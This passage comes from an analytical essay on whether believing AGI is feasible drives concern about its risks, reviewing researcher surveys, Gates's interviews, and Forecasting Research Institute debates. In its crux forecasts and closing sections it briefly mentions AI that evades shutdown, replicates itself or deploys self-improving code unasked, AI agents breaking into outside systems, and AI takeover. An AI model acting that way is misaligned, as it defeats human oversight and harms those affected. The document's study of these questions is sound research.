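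The AI Impacts surveys offer slight evidence against the idea that expecting HLMI sooner makes people much more concerned, since the median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5% while forecasts for HLMI moved much earlier. But the extinction question was premised on HLMI existing, so it was poorly suited to detecting such an effect. To separate the explanations, researchers need to change one belief and see whether the other changes too, as persuasion experiments try to do.

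### Accusations of self-interest

Self-interest could also influence both sets of beliefs, and people on each side accuse the other of it. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum warned that companies might encourage doubts about superintelligence to protect their profits from regulation, as tobacco companies encouraged doubts about the harm from smoking. Baum thought most skepticism up to then was honest intellectual disagreement, and he worried mainly about what might happen if large profits came to depend on skepticism.

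The opposite accusation is that companies exaggerate the dangers. AAAI describes a suspicion that they emphasize extreme outcomes to make their work seem more important and to distract from harm they are already doing. It responds that companies may not benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity, but concedes that a sense of inevitability could discourage people from trying to prevent that outcome, and that immediate harms deserve attention.

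Critics have also questioned the interests of people who study the risks. AI Impacts received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that considers AI a major existential threat, and some researchers suspect that the funding influenced the wording of its survey. Grace replied that her colleagues' beliefs about the risk vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Similar suspicions could apply to academics who compete with AI safety researchers for funding and attention.

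If self-interest strongly influenced ordinary researchers, those in industry should answer differently from academics, and in some respects they do. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI, which fits Baum's concern. But they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% compared with 4%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they benefit from exaggeration and go along with it. Karanam reports that about the same share of both groups named existential risk. This is some evidence against a large effect of self-interest on researchers' fears of extinction, but it doesn't show what motivates the executives who speak publicly for the companies.

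## Interviews with researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, asked 97 AI researchers whether AGI would ever happen and what they thought of two arguments for worrying about it. These interviews are the most direct evidence on whether people who don't believe AGI will happen also dismiss its dangers, because the same people answered both questions and explained their answers.

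### The sample and the script

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The other five were recommended, and Gates (2022) explains in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that they had thought about alignment far more than most. The participants' median age was about 30. About two thirds worked only in universities, and more than half worked in the United States.

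The invitation offered payment for an interview about AI and the future of the field. It did not mention AI safety, which might have attracted people who were already worried. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers accepted, and thinks this favored "friendly, sociable people" who wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. After some general questions, Gates described the rapid progress of AI since 2012 and asked whether people would ever build very general systems, perhaps able to replace all current human jobs, and if so when. Gates then explained the alignment problem with the example of the AI chief executive and asked whether the argument was sound. Next, Gates presented the argument about instrumental incentives with the example of the misleading memo. Toward the end, Gates asked many participants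 whether they would work on alignment and whether the conversation had changed their minds.

Gates put both arguments on the supposition that AGI existed ("imagine we have a CEO AI"), so even a firm disbeliever could accept them.

### Who expected AGI

Of the 97 researchers, 73 (75%) said at some point that AGI would happen. Another 21 (22%) said only that it would never happen, and three gave no clear answer. Among the 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, and 28% gave a very wide range. These figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer.

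The most common reason for saying "never" was that the researcher couldn't see AGI coming from current progress. This is a doubt about current methods rather than about whether AGI is possible. The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and Gates used GPT-3 as an example of an impressive system, so some of the 21 researchers might answer differently today.

The computational neuroscientist in the *Interview with cvgig* thought AGI was at least 50 years away. The neuroscientist argued that rapid recent progress doesn't show that it will continue, because progress that is about to level off looks exponential at first. The neuroscientist also said that researchers do not understand what their networks have learned, and will need to when performance stops improving. General intelligence, in this view, would require agents with bodies that learn while they perceive, and perhaps new hardware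 with circuits that behave like neurons. The neuroscientist still hoped that people would build AGI eventually.

### The asymmetry

At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 researchers who discussed the alignment argument accepted it, as did 55 of the 91 who discussed the argument about instrumental incentives. The table compares these answers with belief in AGI. Its counts are the only whole numbers that fit the totals and correlations that Gates and a colleague, Maheen Shermohammed, published. The table leaves out anyone who did not clearly answer both questions.

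| Argument | View of AGI | Accepted the argument | Did not accept it | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Will happen | 46 | 26 | 64% |
| Alignment problem | Will never happen | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Instrumental incentives | Will happen | 49 | 23 | 68% |
| Instrumental incentives | Will never happen | 6 | 11 | 35% |

Of the 52 people in the table who accepted the alignment argument, 46 (88%) expected AGI. But of the 72 who expected AGI, only 64% accepted the argument. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) concludes that thinking AGI will happen is "approximately a prerequisite" for being concerned about AI risk.

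"Prerequisite" is too strong for either argument alone, since about a third of the disbelievers accepted each one. The word may fit Gates's main measure of sympathy better, because that measure requires accepting both arguments. At most six disbelievers accepted both, and possibly none did.

Most of the asymmetry also has a simpler explanation, which is that more people expected AGI than accepted the alignment argument. Of the 92 people who answered both questions, 78% expected AGI and 57% accepted the argument. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 78% of those who accepted the argument would have expected AGI, and about 57% of those who expected AGI would have accepted the argument. The gap would be 21 percentage points, compared with the 24 points that Gates found. Such an asymmetry is therefore weak evidence about whether one belief depends on the other.

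Comparing believers with disbelievers is more informative. Disbelievers were about half as likely as believers to accept each argument, and differences this large would rarely arise by chance. But the comparison for the alignment argument included only 20 disbelievers, so the share of all such researchers who would accept it might be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

### Accepting an argument and acting on it

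Acceptance of the arguments did not fall steadily as the expected date of AGI got later, although it should have if expecting AGI soon made people more receptive. Researchers who expected AGI in 50 to 200 years accepted the alignment argument less often than those who expected it within 50 years or after more than 200, but they tended to agree most with the argument about instrumental incentives. The groups were small, and these differences may be due to chance.

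The later participants expected AGI, the less interested they were in working on alignment. Those who expected it in more than 200 years were about as uninterested as those who said it would never happen, and all three participants who already worked on alignment expected it within 50 years. Expecting AGI to be far off may give researchers a reason to work on something else, but not a reason to think the argument is wrong.

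The evidence about disbelievers is much weaker here, because Gates tended not to ask people about working on alignment if they had dismissed AGI or the arguments. Only five of the 21 disbelievers have a recorded answer, and all five said no. Among those who expected AGI, 16 of the 45 with a recorded answer were interested in such work or already doing it. Even if disbelievers were just as likely to be interested, all five would say no about 11% of the time.

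### Reasons for rejecting the arguments

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument often said that normal AI development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch failures before anyone relied on the system. Others thought that designers would choose a better objective, or that perfect alignment was unnecessary. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and inferred that a misaligned AI might be no worse than a misaligned person. The main objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that developers would not give a system such an objective and that people or other AI systems would supervise it.

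All of these objections assume that AGI exists and give reasons to think that people could manage it. This explains how 26 researchers could expect AGI and still not accept the alignment argument. Field's survey of machine learning researchers similarly found that beliefs about control were closely related to concern. Persuading these researchers that AGI is feasible would do little to change their minds about the danger, since they already think it is.

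Seventeen researchers said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Seven said they would need to know what type of AGI people were going to build before they could discuss its safety. This last answer is a version of the practical claim, so working researchers do make that claim, though few of Gates's participants did.

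### How skeptics responded

Of the 21 disbelievers, 20 gave a usable answer about the alignment argument, but only 17 have a recorded answer about instrumental incentives, compared with 72 of the 73 people who expected AGI. Some disbelievers may have lost patience with the subject by the time incentives came up, but Gates also skipped questions when a participant seemed uninterested. The missing answers may therefore reflect Gates's expectations of disbelievers as much as how they would have responded.

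When Gates presented the alignment argument, the neuroscientist replied, "Oh, I completely agree." The neuroscientist's reason was partly political, a doubt that a society, or even a company, could ever agree clearly on what an AI's objective should be.

The neuroscientist also argued from existing neural networks, which can give an absurd answer after a tiny change to an image. This suggests that the networks are not doing what their designers think. The neuroscientist expected such problems to be "much, much, much worse" in a general AI that dealt with people over long periods.

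But the neuroscientist had never heard the term "AI alignment" before the interview, and described working on such problems as "something to get to eventually". This is also a single interview with someone who thought AGI was far off, not impossible, so it can't show the reasoning of the six disbelievers who accepted the alignment argument.

### Changes of mind

Thirty people said at some point that AGI would not happen, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Four of the nine said it would take more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years, and two said less than 50 years. Gates checked four of these conversations and found that each person had said AGI would not happen before giving an estimate.

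Some of the nine may have changed their minds as they thought about the question. Others may have used "never" loosely, to mean that they could not imagine how AGI would come about, and then given a distant date when Gates pressed them. Either way, nearly a third of the people who said "never" did not firmly believe it, which is another reason not to take the word literally in surveys.

Near the end of the interviews, Gates asked many participants whether they had changed their minds about anything. Of the 58 who answered, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer. The correlation between expecting AGI and reporting a change of mind was 0.24, and a correlation at least this strong would appear about 7% of the time if the two were unrelated (p = 0.07). The figures imply that only one of eight disbelievers reported a change, compared with 23 of 49 people who expected AGI.

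The way Gates sorted the answers exaggerates this difference, which might otherwise suggest that disbelievers are unusually stubborn. Gates counted the nine people who first said "never" and then gave a date as expecting AGI, so the remaining disbelievers are only those who did not abandon "never" during the interview. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds.

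At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the participants to ask about the effects of the interview, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Belief in AGI correlated only weakly (0.10) with reporting a lasting effect. The correlation should have been stronger if disbelievers were much harder to influence than other people.

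Gates did not ask what the lasting effect of the interviews was. About 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of those who had not accepted it. Some people in the latter group may have come to take the argument more seriously after more thought. Others may have found better reasons to reject it, or just remembered an interesting conversation. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have reported a change in their beliefs about AI over the same months without an interview.

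Interest in alignment also poorly predicted what people did later. None of the 13 who had told Gates they might be interested in working on it reported a new action. The 12 who did report one had either said they were not interested or not answered the question.

### Other explanations for the link

The interviews can't establish that belief in AGI leads to concern, and some features of the method could have produced a link on their own. One assistant did most of the sorting of answers into categories, with help and occasional corrections from Gates, who did not comprehensively check the assistant's work. Both could see each participant's other answers while sorting. An assistant who knew that a researcher had dismissed AGI might have been quicker to read a vague remark about alignment as a rejection.

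Differences in agreeableness could also account for some of the link, because of how answers were counted. Anyone who ever called an argument valid counts as accepting it, and anyone who ever said AGI would happen counts as expecting it. An agreeable participant who briefly conceded each point would therefore count as expecting AGI and accepting both arguments. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid at different times.

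Gates always asked about AGI first. A researcher who has just said that AGI will never happen may feel inconsistent calling it dangerous a few minutes later. Gates could have tested this by asking half the participants about the arguments first, but did not.

Gates, the interviewer, told the neuroscientist after the last question, "I'm part of the AI alignment community", and had earlier answered the neuroscientist's doubts about AGI by describing the surprising results of OpenAI and DeepMind. When publishing the transcripts, Gates compared such interviews to therapy, since the relationship between the two people affects how open they are to new ideas, independently of how persuasive the arguments are. A friendly interviewer is good at getting people to talk, but some interviewees may have agreed with Gates out of politeness.

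The rank of a participant's university is another possible common cause. Gates found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37) and to expect AGI (0.27). Perhaps they hear more about recent advances and meet more people who worry about them. But rank probably explains only part of the link between expecting AGI and accepting the alignment argument. Rank had a correlation of 0.28 with accepting that argument, so if rank were the only connection, the correlation between the two beliefs would be roughly 0.27 × 0.28, or 0.08. The actual correlation was 0.28, so rank might account for about a quarter of it.

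Researchers' fields may also have influenced their views. Those in computer vision were less likely than others to expect AGI, and more than half of them did not accept the alignment argument. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments, though 30 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument had not heard of alignment before. Gates examined many such relationships without correcting for their number, so some are probably coincidences.

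### Interviews about automating AI research

By 2025, companies were openly trying to build AI that could do AI research, so interviewers could ask about a danger that seemed much closer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four used to work at them, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

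The interviewers asked 25 participants about AI systems that could contribute meaningfully to developing the most advanced models. They also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than before, until the process can continue without people. Twenty participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify other risks, because a system that speeds up AI research brings every dangerous ability closer. Seventeen worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

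Sixteen participants doubted that explosive growth would occur for technical reasons, including shortages of computing power and data. At least 11 of them must therefore also have ranked automated AI research among the worst risks. Several participants thought AI would learn to carry out experiments more easily than to judge which ideas were worth testing. Even without explosive growth, a system that made research several times faster could leave governments and safety researchers too little time to respond.

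These interviews are of little use for understanding people who think the danger is impossible, since only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. The high level of concern also partly results from how Field and colleagues found their participants. They invited 182 people, including some who had written papers on self-improving AI, and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. Gates's random selection from conference authors gives a better idea of ordinary researchers, even though few accepted the invitation.

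Most researchers at the leading AI companies thought the path to automated AI research was fairly clear and would consist of steady improvements to existing systems. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with a groundbreaking idea, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will prove groundbreaking. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

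Participants suggested several reasons for the difference. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched AI improve quickly and had seen earlier predictions of its limits fail. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, and their colleagues reward criticism. A professor described skepticism as "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticize seem uninformed. Companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and depend on investors who may like to hear about it.

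Whose opinion deserves more weight depends on which explanation is right. If company researchers are more confident because they have seen unpublished results, outsiders should take their confidence as evidence. If believers were simply more likely to join the companies, their confidence mostly reflects who joined. The interviews can't distinguish between these possibilities. Field also developed the categories for analyzing the answers without a second person to check whether they would classify the answers the same way.

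In 2022, Gates found little difference between academics and people in industry. Both arguments were accepted by 44% of academics, a slightly higher share than in industry. But Gates's industry group included people at many kinds of companies, while Field and colleagues separated out those at five leading developers. Three years of rapid progress may also have widened the gap.

The 2025 interviews also suggest that a researcher's workplace affects whether they discuss the risks. One company researcher said colleagues discussed them "even if people in the labs are not believers in AGI", because senior managers encouraged it. The same researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said anyone who raised it at a university might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If these accounts are typical, some researchers who don't believe in AGI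 discuss its risks because their employers encourage it, while some academics who expect AGI avoid the subject.

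## Structured debates and persuasion experiments

If people don't worry about AGI because they doubt it can be built, then people who have studied the dangers and still disagree about them should also disagree about whether AGI can be built. Surveys and conference interviews can't test this well, because most of their participants had thought little about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with opposing views and given them weeks or months to argue.

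### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. As Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good arguments. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring on long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

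Despite these incentives, neither side persuaded the other much. Superforecasters moved closer to one another, with the standard deviation of their AGI forecasts falling by 42% during the tournament, while the AI experts' standard deviation tripled. But only five AI experts answered the question, so one changed answer could have had a large effect on their figure.

That question asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom would affirm, by a given year, that AGI existed. The table shows the median answers for 2100 next to the tournament's median estimates of the risk of human extinction caused by AI. The extinction medians appear in a later report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Dividing the risk of extinction by the chance of AGI gives a rough estimate of the risk if AGI is developed.

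| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists, according to Bostrom | 74.8% | 87% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Implied risk of extinction if AGI is built | 0.5% | 3.4% |

The experts' probability of AGI was 1.2 times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction was nearly eight times as high. If the superforecasters had adopted only the experts' probability of AGI, their estimate of extinction would have risen from 0.38% to 0.44%, whereas adopting only the experts' conditional risk (the probability of extinction given AGI) would have raised it to 2.6%. Dividing the probability of an AI catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, by the probability of AGI gives conditional risks of 2.8% for the superforecasters and 14% for the experts.

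These conditional risks are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median of the forecasters' own conditional risks. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 20%, 75% and 90%, and the chance of extinction at 0.4%, 3% and 0.1% respectively. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for AGI gives about 0.5%, but the forecasters' own conditional risks are 2%, 4% and 0.1%, with a median of 2%. The two medians in each column of the table may also come from different groups of people, since only 27 to 32 superforecasters and the five experts answered the question about AGI. Some forecasters may have included extinction caused by AI that is not AGI.

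The groups also disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would. The superforecasters gave it a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, and the experts gave it 46%. An earlier arrival leaves more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong. If AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' answers imply that the world will have it for an average of about 35 years before 2100, and the experts' answers imply about 45. Even if the risk grew in proportion to those years, timing would make the experts' conditional risk only about 1.3 times as high as the superforecasters', not seven times.

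The AGI forecasts depend heavily on the question's wording, as a survey after the tournament showed. It asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster said 13%, although those who had also answered the Bostrom question had given a median of 21% there for the earlier date of 2050. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, nearly the same date. The survey did not reward accuracy, so people may have answered less carefully.

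The survey is still a useful check because 23 AI experts answered it. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 20%, about one and a half times the superforecasters' 13%. This difference is larger than in the tournament but far too small to explain an eightfold difference in extinction forecasts.

### Scoring the near-term forecasts

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These 38 include questions about renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

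On AI, however, the experts seem to have done better. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, superforecasters had given the AI progress that then occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both figures are low, and both groups expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad later than 2025, when it reached that standard. Superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and experts in 2030.

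This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of AGI's feasibility, but raising it has little effect on their estimate of extinction risk. Even if AGI were certain, the extinction risk implied by their forecasts would be only 0.5%. The errors matter more if that conditional risk also assumes slow change. Someone who thinks society will have decades to notice and correct dangerous AI should be less confident after progress has repeatedly come sooner than expected.

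### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that its participants had never properly engaged with the case for concern about AI. The writer Scott Alexander thought many of them had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

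They recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, and began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

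The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments well.

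The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The median skeptic's probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, so these changes might have happened without any debate.

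| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Implied conditional risk | 0.13% | 23% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, a standard close to many definitions of AGI. The skeptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did, so disagreement about feasibility explains none of the gap in risk. However, the skeptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Subtracting these figures from each group's estimate for powerful AI leaves a chance of wide deployment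 of about 70% for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group, a small difference compared with the more than hundredfold gap in conditional risk.

The institute chose participants who disagreed about the danger, so the size of that gap does not show how divided researchers are in general. But it did not choose them for their views on feasibility, and the skeptics could easily have doubted that powerful AI would arrive. However, someone who finds AGI absurd is unlikely to spend 80 hours discussing it, even for pay, so feasibility may still be the main obstacle for people who would have refused to take part.

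The groups did disagree about a more demanding kind of feasibility, as the 405-year gap in the last row of the table suggests. Three of the skeptics answered "never". They and others argued that even AI that could do more than 95% of cognitive tasks would leave a "long tail" of important tasks to people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would take much longer to develop. The question is hard to interpret, though. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), a summary of the project by Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether the question covered people who deferred to trustworthy AI advisers or gradually turned themselves into AIs, neither of which would necessarily be a disaster.

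Greenblatt also objected to the emphasis on extinction, which he considered perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a billion people alive would not count, although Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk includes such cases.

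The groups were closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The median forecast that AI would cause at least one of these was 30% among skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. For the period before 2100, the medians were 7.6% and 35%. The skeptics' medians for the three periods within the thousand years add up to about 40% rather than 30%, which shows that medians can't safely be added or divided. Still, the skeptics clearly expected much of the danger to come later, and many of them took it seriously, with one writing, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

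### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the moderators came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each event, participants estimated its probability and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The institute used these answers to calculate what their risk estimates would be if the event did not happen.

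| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' risk if it happens | Skeptics' risk if not | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 24% |
| AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 0.21% | 0.10% | 30% | 21% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |

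These answers are the project's closest test of whether evidence of capability would increase concern. The median skeptic's estimate hardly changed when skeptics supposed a success in mathematics, doubled when they supposed that AI could improve AI by itself, and rose tenfold when they supposed that evaluators had found the dangerous abilities in the last row. Based on these answers, the recent mathematical breakthroughs should have had little effect on skeptics. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems are closer to what skeptics said would raise their estimates, but the event in the last row requires evaluators to find all three abilities.

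The last row was also the crux that would have reduced disagreement the most, though not by much. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic they call Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap between the two would grow from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. If they did not, it would shrink to about 19 points. The report combines the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities.

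Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the answer would reduce the expected gap to 21.48 points, removing 5.35% of the disagreement. But averaging the two gaps with those weights gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. The figures probably differ because the researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then convert the percentage back into points.

People are not very good at predicting how they will react to future events. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates of existential risk, but some then lowered them because governments had begun to take notice. When the institute asked for a quick forecast, the median concerned participant's estimate rose to 37% if two disasters happened in which AI killed increasing numbers of people. After about an hour's thought about a similar question, the median estimate fell to 17%,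 which was lower than the estimate if no such disasters happened.

Among the questions about events before 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. The skeptics cared more about whether superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply copying others.

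Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The skeptics thought extinction would require a long series of unlikely events and wanted real examples before trusting theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought many things would have to go right for humans to survive alongside much more intelligent machines, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. An argument that AGI is feasible would not settle which group has the better starting point.

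Other research also suggests that the main disagreement is about what AI systems will do. *Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, traces disagreement over existential risk to different assumptions about how much of a complex system's behavior its designers determine and how much emerges without anyone planning it. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the finding matches the dispute over control that divided the researchers in Field's survey.

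Adversarial collaborations in other fields can also end without convergence. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Few abandoned their original theory, though many gained a more detailed view of the problem.

### Why debates cannot show cause and effect

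Neither of the institute's projects shows whether changing people's beliefs about AGI's feasibility changes their beliefs about its danger, or vice versa. Participants heard arguments about both together, and there was no control group that heard neither. The 2023 skeptics already thought powerful AI was 90% likely, so there was almost no room to make them more confident.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. It compares people's answers before and after the event on three outcomes: their estimates of existential risk from AI, their confidence, and the priority they gave to reducing the risk. But the audience had chosen to hear about the subject, and there was no comparison group. None of the three outcomes measures whether people came to think AGI was more feasible.

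Random assignment provides the missing comparison group. Field randomly assigned researchers to read one of four texts, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect, and the texts did not separate whether AGI is feasible from whether it is dangerous. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, for example, discusses both.

Conversation may be more effective than a fixed text at changing a specific belief. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* describes earlier experiments in which conversations with an AI, using evidence tailored to each person's beliefs, produced large and lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories. It reports that such dialogues also work when people think they are talking to a human. The same method could address each person's actual reason for doubting AGI, whether that is Gödel's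 theorem or the shortcomings of current models, although these doubts are not conspiracy theories and many are reasonable.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes people's belief in feasibility alone and then measures their concern. An experiment that did so could assign people at random to four groups:

- The feasibility group discusses evidence that AGI can be built, with no mention of danger.
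- The danger group discusses why AGI would be dangerous if someone built it, with no mention of how likely that is.
- The combined group discusses feasibility and then danger.
- The comparison group discusses something unrelated.

Everyone would estimate the chance of AGI by 2100, the conditional risk and the overall risk before the conversation, just after it and a month later. The researchers would also offer a choice that takes a little effort, such as spending 20 minutes on a paper about AI safety or on one about something else. They would need this because the psychological claim is about whether people engage with the subject, which probabilities alone can't show.

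Suppose the feasibility group starts with a 20% credence in AGI and a conditional risk of 10%, so their overall risk is 2%. If the conversation raises their credence to 40% and their conditional risk stays at 10%, their overall risk should double to 4% from arithmetic alone. If it rose to 8%, their conditional risk must also have doubled, to 20%, perhaps because they were now imagining a different kind of AGI. If they still gave 10% for the conditional risk and 2% for the overall risk, their answers would be inconsistent with the formula.

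Comparing the danger group with the combined group would best test the psychological claim. If disbelief makes people dismiss arguments about danger, those arguments should have more effect on people who have just heard a good case for feasibility. For example, the danger conversation might raise estimates of the conditional risk by two percentage points on its own, but by six points after a discussion of feasibility. If the increase were the same in both groups, doubts about feasibility would not be what stops people from accepting the arguments.

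An experiment of this kind would need about 3,100 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects of the danger conversation with and without the case for feasibility. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had almost that many, so such an experiment may be possible with experts, though far fewer might agree to a long conversation.

Changing only one belief would be harder, because evidence of capability, such as a demonstration that AI can break into computer networks, can also be frightening. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation or results in pure mathematics would suit the feasibility group better, and the researchers should check in a pilot study that readers don't see them as warnings. They could also give some believers the best arguments that AGI is impossible and see whether their concern falls.

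The researchers would also have to seek out disbelievers. If 3% of AI researchers think AGI is practically impossible, a sample of 3,100 would include only about 93 of them, or 23 per group. That is about the number of people who read each text in Field's experiment, and it is too few to show whether a moderate change in belief made disbelievers more willing to consider the danger.
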